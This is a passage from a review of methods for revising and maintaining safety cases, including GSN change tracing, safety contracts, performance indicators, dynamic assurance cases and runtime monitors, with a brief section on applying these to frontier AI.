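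Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce to identify several reasons why safety cases were hard to revise. Engineers overlooked changes that seemed harmless, and they struggled to trace the effects of a change through a long document. They also lacked a way to justify how much of the case they had chosen to revise. Often they could not tell whether a change broke an assumption, because nobody had written the assumption down.

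### Tracing a change through the links

To deal with these problems, Kelly and McDermid proposed a method with five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the elements of the goal structure that it challenges, and mark each with a cross.
3. Follow the links to see which other elements it may affect.
4. Decide on a remedy.
5. Repair the argument, from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence.

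The remedy may damage another part of the argument, so engineers may have to go through the steps several times.

Recognising a challenge can be the hardest part of revising an argument. Some challenges are obvious, such as a new regulation or a plan to run a nuclear reactor beyond its intended life, but others develop slowly. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer in a train cab that warns the driver of a signal passed at danger. If it sounds more often than necessary, the driver may learn to cancel it without thinking. The buzzer would still work as designed, but the safety case's assumption that drivers respond to it would no longer hold. A log of equipment failures would not record this, so somebody would have to watch how drivers behave.

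The rules for following the links depend on what has changed. A challenge to a solution casts doubt on the goals that rely on it, and then on the goals above those. If a goal itself has to change, the engineer must also check its contexts and everything that supports it. A change to a context has the widest effect because it casts doubt on the goal it is attached to and every element below that goal.

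For example, here is a small argument for the driverless shuttle, with two changes that might challenge it:

| Element | Content | Mechanics fit new brake pads | The operator extends the service to dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of the top goal | The town-centre route in daylight | Not in question | **Challenged first** |
| Top goal | The shuttle stops before it reaches anyone on a crossing | In question | In question |
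| Detector goal | The detector reports everyone on a crossing from 50 metres away | Not in question | In question |
| Detector solution | Recordings of whole approaches to crossings | Not in question | In question |
| Braking goal | The shuttle stops within 30 metres of a report | In question | In question |
| Braking solution | Track tests in which the shuttle stopped within 24 metres | **Challenged first** | In question |

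These are only the elements that each change might affect. The rules are deliberately pessimistic, so an engineer has to decide how far the effects actually spread. Suppose new track tests show that the shuttle needs 27 metres to stop. The braking goal allows 30, so it still holds and the engineer does not need to trace the change further. If the shuttle needed 33 metres, the engineer would have to change the braking goal to, say, 35 metres. The top goal would still follow, because the detector reports people from 50 metres away. Kelly and McDermid compare a safety margin like this to the crumple zone of a car, and recommend building margins into an argument so that small changes do not spread.

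If the service is extended to dusk, any of the six elements may no longer hold. The engineer will probably decide that brakes work equally well in the dark and leave the braking goal unchanged. Kelly and McDermid suggest recording the reason for each such decision on the diagram, because a mistaken decision can hide the consequences of a change. A colleague who read the note might point out that the road is often damper in the evening, which could affect braking.

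Their software, called SAM, prompted the engineer, who made the decisions, to consider each possible effect. They considered software vital for all but trivial examples. Checking every effect is still a burden more than two decades later. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that engineers still maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost, and that methods for tracing changes tend to be too pessimistic.

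### Choosing and making a repair

Kelly and McDermid illustrate the remaining steps with the safety argument for a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The computer must respond in less than five seconds. Code analysis gives a worst-case response time of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool has a flaw. This casts doubt on the 2.7-second claim, and possibly on the five-second claim it supports.

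In general, engineers can restore an argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the conditions in which the claim applies, or finding more evidence. Here they could also leave the damage unrepaired for a while, because the tests independently support the five-second claim with a large margin. The argument would be weaker, since 2.4 seconds is only the slowest response observed. Under Version 3 of the standard, they would also have to redraw the argument to show that it now relies on the tests alone.

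Kelly and McDermid think the best remedy is probably to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. The engineers first check whether this would affect anything else. They find an assumption that the instruction times used in the analysis are correct, and they have to preserve it in the new analysis. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they leave the five-second claim as it is, change 2.7 to 2.9 in the claim below it and replace the old report.

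The method can miss effects that do not follow GSN's links. For example, a fault tree may take its figures from an analysis of how components fail. If both are solutions in the argument, GSN has no link between them, so an engineer could replace the failure analysis without noticing that the fault tree is now out of date. Kelly and McDermid therefore want a separate record of how the items of evidence depend on each other.

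### Preparing for change with safety contracts

Omar Jaradat wanted engineers to know, before a change, which parts of a safety case would be most sensitive to it. In *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, Jaradat (2015) notes that the Clapham Junction crash followed maintenance work in which somebody installed new signal wiring without properly terminating the old wires. Staff did not fully understand why they had to check the wiring afterwards. The signalling had no safety case, and Jaradat suggests that one explaining why those checks mattered might have helped.

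A safety contract records what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. It resembles the contract between two argument modules but concerns parts of the system. Earlier researchers had shown how to write and use these contracts but had paid little attention to deriving them. Jaradat derives them from a fault tree, by finding the events for which the smallest change has the largest effect on the result. Attaching the contracts for these events to the related parts of the safety argument shows engineers what to check if the events become more likely.

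The repaired argument for the two-lane shutdown system shows how this works. The whole system may fail on one demand in a million. If everything else stays the same, it can tolerate these increases:

| Part | Failure rate in the argument | Highest tolerable rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,010 | 9% |
| The switch | 1 in 10 million | 1.7 in 10 million | 74% |

The lanes are more sensitive than the switch, even though the switch has no backup. A contract for a lane could state that the system meets its target if this lane fails on at most one demand in 1,010, the other lane on at most one in 1,100 and the switch on at most one in ten million. If a supplier offered a cheaper valve sensor, an engineer could compare its failure rate with the contract before reopening the safety case.

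*Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, 2018) also compares the thresholds in contracts with operating data, so engineers can learn that a lane has deteriorated even if nobody has deliberately changed it. Jaradat calls the preliminary findings promising. He developed the earlier technique on hypothetical and real systems, including a wheel-braking system. That work shows that engineers can apply the technique, but not how much work it saves over a product's life. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) offers another way to find the parts of a safety case that a change affects.

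### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous vehicles to set safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that the standard treats a breach of the threshold as a violation of the claim. Even if an indicator stays within its threshold, the claim may still be false in some way that the indicator does not measure.

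Lagging indicators count harm or serious incidents that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as a backup system that activates unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not let developers rely on lagging indicators alone.

Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in every 10,000 encounters. In the first 20,000 encounters, it misses five. At the limit, the expected number is two, so the observed rate is 2.5 times what the claim allows. But chance alone could produce this result. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the probability of five or more misses would be

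1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6 + 2⁴/24) ≈ 0.053

or about 5%.

The burden of proof is on the developer, who has claimed that the shuttle is safe, so a project manager can't justify letting it carry on as before just because the result is not statistically significant. The new data make the developer's claim less credible. If the only possibilities were a rate at the limit and a rate 2.5 times as high, exactly five misses would be nearly five times as likely at the higher rate. An engineer who had been 90% confident in the lower rate should now be about 65% confident. The shuttle would need about 85,000 further encounters without another miss to show with 95% confidence that the claim is true.

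Five misses also don't prove there is a fault. If 40 indicators were all exactly at their limits, about two would give a result this unusual by chance in each measurement period. Grounding the fleet each time would be expensive, and engineers might start to ignore the alarms, as the train drivers did with their buzzer.

The circumstances of the five misses matter more than whether the probability is 4% or 6%. Three people missed together in one group are weaker evidence of a high failure rate than three separate misses. If all five were children crossing in low sun, the detector has a serious problem that doesn't show in the average over 20,000 encounters. The engineers should also ask how the shuttle recorded the misses. Suppose a second sensor checks the detector but finds only half of the people the detector misses. With a failure rate exactly at the limit, the expected number of recorded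 misses would be one, and the chance of recording five or more would fall to about 0.4%.

A reasonable response would be to mark the claim as in doubt, slow the shuttle near crossings and examine every miss within a few days. Ratiu and colleagues list similar options, from lowering the speed to keeping the whole fleet off the road. Engineers can also change the software, the training data or the safety case. They should agree on the rules before the data arrive, because a team under pressure to keep running can find a reason to dismiss a breach. For example, they could agree to investigate after four misses in 20,000 encounters and suspend the service after seven. If the true miss rate were exactly at the limit, seven or more misses would occur less than 0.5% of the time.

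### Dynamic assurance cases

An indicator can show that a claim may be false, but engineers still have to work out what this means for the rest of the argument. A dynamic assurance case is one that software partly updates from data gathered in operation. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. Engineers identify what they are uncertain about in a safety case, monitor those things in service, use the data to update their confidence in the claims and respond if that confidence falls too far. The paper describes principles and a life cycle and identifies what a more formal version would need, but it is more a proposal for a research programme than a tested method.

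Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) argue in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that a conventional argument written at design time was invalid from the start if engineers have to update it after operation begins. This is fair when experience reveals an omission, such as the switch in the shutdown system. It seems too harsh when the operator extends a daylight service to dusk, since the original argument covered only daylight and may have been sound. But their view explains why later NASA work concentrates on updating estimates of risk and leaves most of the argument alone.

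#### NASA's estimates of risk in operation

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses "practical drift", in which people gradually relax safeguards to get more work done. Each change seems harmless because no accident follows. To detect this drift, Denney and Pai connect the safety argument to a model of how a hazard develops and of the barriers that should stop it. They measure how often each barrier fails, recalculate the probability of an accident and divide it by the approved probability to get a risk ratio. A ratio above 1 means the risk has risen.

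Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position. One barrier disengages the network when its estimates become unreliable. In 32 flight tests the barrier works 24 times, which gives a success rate of 75%. Operators then allow a longer delay before the network disengages, so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. In the next ten taxiing operations there are four failures. Combining these with the flight tests gives

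(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The estimated chance that the runway markings are obscured also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. Together, the changes raise the probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway from 16 to 24 in a million. The risk ratio is 1.49, but the risk is still in the "low" category. The engineers would know before any aircraft had left the runway that, if operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 240 in a million, which is 15 times the original figure and above the approved limit.

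The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation wrongly counts six of the ten operations as successes for the barrier. To estimate how often the markings are obscured, Denney and Pai assume that this happened in the other four operations and that the barrier failed each time. By the same reasoning, the barrier was not needed in the six they count as successes. Leaving those six out would lower its success rate to 67% and raise the calculated risk further. This mistake is easy to make with operating data, because equipment that was not needed looks much like equipment that worked.

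Denney and Pai have a preliminary version in NASA's AdvoCATE software. It imports data from simulations or sensors as they arrive and shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its threshold. It currently uses only average values in the calculation, so a success rate from ten operations affects the result as much as the same rate from ten thousand.

#### ENTRUST and self-adaptive software

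Some systems change their own configuration while they run. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns, Habli, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for these systems called ENTRUST. Before release, engineers verify the software that will control the changes and draw a partly completed GSN argument, with placeholders for evidence that will not exist until the system is running.

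Their main example is an underwater vehicle that has to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every ten metres while its sensors use no more than 120 joules. Suppose it travels at 2 metres per second and its one active sensor takes five readings a second, of which 90% are accurate. Over ten metres, that gives

5 × (10 / 2) × 0.9 = 22.5

accurate readings. If the sensor slows to four readings a second, the number falls to 18, which is too low. Slowing the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second would bring it back to 22.5.

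ENTRUST monitors the reading rates and puts them into a mathematical model of the vehicle. The PRISM tool then checks which combinations of speed and sensors meet the requirements. ENTRUST chooses one, changes the vehicle's settings and puts the new verification results into the GSN argument. If it cannot find a suitable configuration within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Each version of the argument stays on file, so an auditor can later see why the vehicle slowed down.

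Calinescu and colleagues built two proof-of-concept systems, the underwater vehicle and a currency trading service, and report that ENTRUST worked for both. The systems differ enough to suggest that the method has wider uses. However, ENTRUST assumes that the requirements and the system under control are already correct, so the software can show that the vehicle still takes 20 measurements in every ten metres, but not whether 20 is enough.

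#### Certificates with conditions

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are meant for systems whose parts may come from different manufacturers and connect for the first time in operation. Nobody can write a complete safety case in advance for every combination of such parts, so each part carries a machine-readable certificate stating what it guarantees if other parts meet certain demands. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) traces the idea to a 2013 paper.

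Suppose the shuttle can receive reports from a camera at a crossing. The shuttle's certificate might allow 8 metres per second if the camera's certificate guarantees that every pedestrian is reported within a fifth of a second and the radio link is working. Otherwise, it might allow only 4 metres per second, at which the shuttle can stop in 8 metres instead of 24. At each crossing, the shuttle's software would compare the two certificates, check the radio link and select the speed.

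The system takes measurements in operation, called runtime evidence, and uses them to recalculate which guarantees apply. It does not write a new safety argument. According to *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities* (2021), experts or an authorised body issue each certificate after a strict manual check of the argument behind it. This division of work is sensible, although the experts have to foresee every condition that matters. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) cites a report on practical experience with ConSerts on microcontrollers and in the cloud, but this use doesn't show that the certificates make the combined systems safer.

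*Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* proposes combining dynamic safety cases with argument modules and including the argument in the running system, so that software can reassess the safety case when the system rearranges its parts.

### Monitors attached to claims

More recent work connects operating data directly to elements of a GSN diagram. The labels that Abeywickrama and colleagues add to goals in their 2025 framework would support two kinds of runtime monitor:

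- An *assumption monitor* checks what the engineers assumed about the sensors or the control loop. If the assumption fails, the software marks the goal as reopened and attaches a record of what happened.
- A *confidence monitor* tracks a score for a goal and reopens the goal if the score falls below a set level.

Each goal would also have an estimate of the effort needed to replace its evidence. After a change, engineers would sort the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain, then use these estimates and the importance of each goal to decide what to do first. Software could repeat a proof that takes little effort, while people would deal with the most serious claims. So far, the monitors have only been proposed.

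Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, have run a confidence monitor in simulation. Their example is a vehicle component that detects traffic cones around roadworks. For each claim, they divide a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the three shares are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

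disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increase the uncertainty because the test images might not be good enough.

In operation, the monitor processes ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If engineers added these frames to the test results, one bad frame in ten would lower the success rate only from 95.66% to 95.63%. Herd and Heinemann want a faster warning, so their method moves some belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs. Belief then recovers slowly over frames without violations. The disadvantage is that the score no longer follows the usual rules for updating a probability, so a score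 of 0.9 does not mean that the claim has a 90% chance of being true.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of threshold. A detector that missed four cones in ten in every frame would never cause a violation, so the software would increase its confidence score for a claim based on finding 96% of them. The method also treats each set of ten frames as independent, which is doubtful for a video of one road. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but on a real road the software would need another way to identify what the detector had missed.

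OntoGSN deals with the simpler problem of finding the affected parts of a large argument. It stores the argument as a graph that engineers can search with questions such as "Which solutions did we add more than 180 days ago?" It also contains 58 rules. For example, if an engineer marks an assumption as invalid, the software also marks the goals that depend on it as invalid. Bueno Momčilović tested the software with standard checking tools and a set of such questions, and consulted people who maintain the GSN standard. He points out that the software does not check the meaning of the statements in the boxes.

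The software's rule for assumptions that are not true goes too far, at least as the paper summarises it, because it marks any claim that depends on one as not true either. A false assumption only removes the support for a claim. A shuttle whose safety case assumed a dry road may still stop in time on a wet one.

### Updating safety cases for frontier AI

Bueno Momčilović demonstrates OntoGSN on an argument that a large language model can resist hostile prompts. If someone finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards), an engineer can record it as a defeater and ask which goals and strategies it affects. This is useful because new jailbreaks can appear long after a model's release.

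*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider system for revising these arguments. It combines safety performance indicators, borrowed from autonomous vehicles, with arguments that software can partly check. The paper demonstrates the system on a template for cyberattack risks, so it does not show how the system would perform on a developer's real safety case.

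The template relies on the model failing certain test tasks. Suppose somebody releases a program that helps the same model plan longer attacks. The old tests did not measure what the model can do with this program, so all of the results are in question. Software could flag those results and repeat the tests with the program. But if the model now passed them, somebody would have to write a different argument, because updating the figures would not repair the old one.

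### What automatic updates miss

Ratiu and colleagues list eleven challenges to using safety performance indicators. The broadest is that there may be no set of indicators that is enough for a complex system in an open environment. After the Cruise collision, for example, an indicator that counted how often vehicles successfully pulled out of traffic after a crash would have recorded a success while the robotaxi dragged a woman along the road.

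To find such gaps, they propose "meta-indicators", which measure how well the other indicators work. One alerts engineers when a loss occurs even though every lower-level indicator is within its threshold. If the shuttle hit somebody while its detector and brakes both met their limits, that would be strong evidence that the engineers had failed to measure something important, but it would come only after the collision. Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy suggested in 2023 that engineers choose what to monitor by asking what could contradict each claim. This should lead to better indicators, but only for contradictions that somebody thinks of.

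Even a good indicator may give its warning too late. A single shuttle that meets 100 pedestrians a day needs 200 days to reach 20,000 encounters. A large fleet could reach that number in one day. But if its detector misses 2.5 people in 10,000, the fleet would miss another 70 during a two-week investigation unless the operator slowed it. Leading indicators can give more time if they predict harm. UL 4600 recommends comparing their predictions with the lagging indicators and adjusting them, so engineers find out how good the predictions are only after some incidents have happened.

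The software that updates the argument can fail too. If the shuttle loses its data connection in the same places where it misses pedestrians, the recorded failure rate will be too low. The safety case therefore needs claims that the records are complete, the calculations are correct and the thresholds are suitable, with evidence for each. Calinescu and colleagues provide test results for part of the ENTRUST software, which other projects can reuse. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) still lists continuing confidence in the assurance measures as one of the main challenges. Updating a confidence score every few seconds does not answer Graydon and Holloway's criticism that nobody has shown such scores to be trustworthy.

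Automatic updates also make it harder to know what a regulator has approved. If the argument has changed a thousand times since the approval, somebody needs to decide which of those changes the approval covers. Herd and Heinemann expect regulators to prefer periodic summaries and a record of decisions to a live stream of data.

The most serious danger is that new data will raise confidence in an argument that is missing a part. Suppose the shutdown system's engineers had never added the switch to their safety case. Years of good data about the lanes would raise their confidence in both lane claims, and software would raise the top goal's score accordingly. The switch would still jam on one demand in ten thousand. None of the software described here is designed to detect the omission. ENTRUST completes a pattern that people have already chosen, and Denney and Pai leave changes to the set of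 barriers for later work. An engineer could find the switch in an afternoon by tracing the path from the lanes to the valve, without any operating data.
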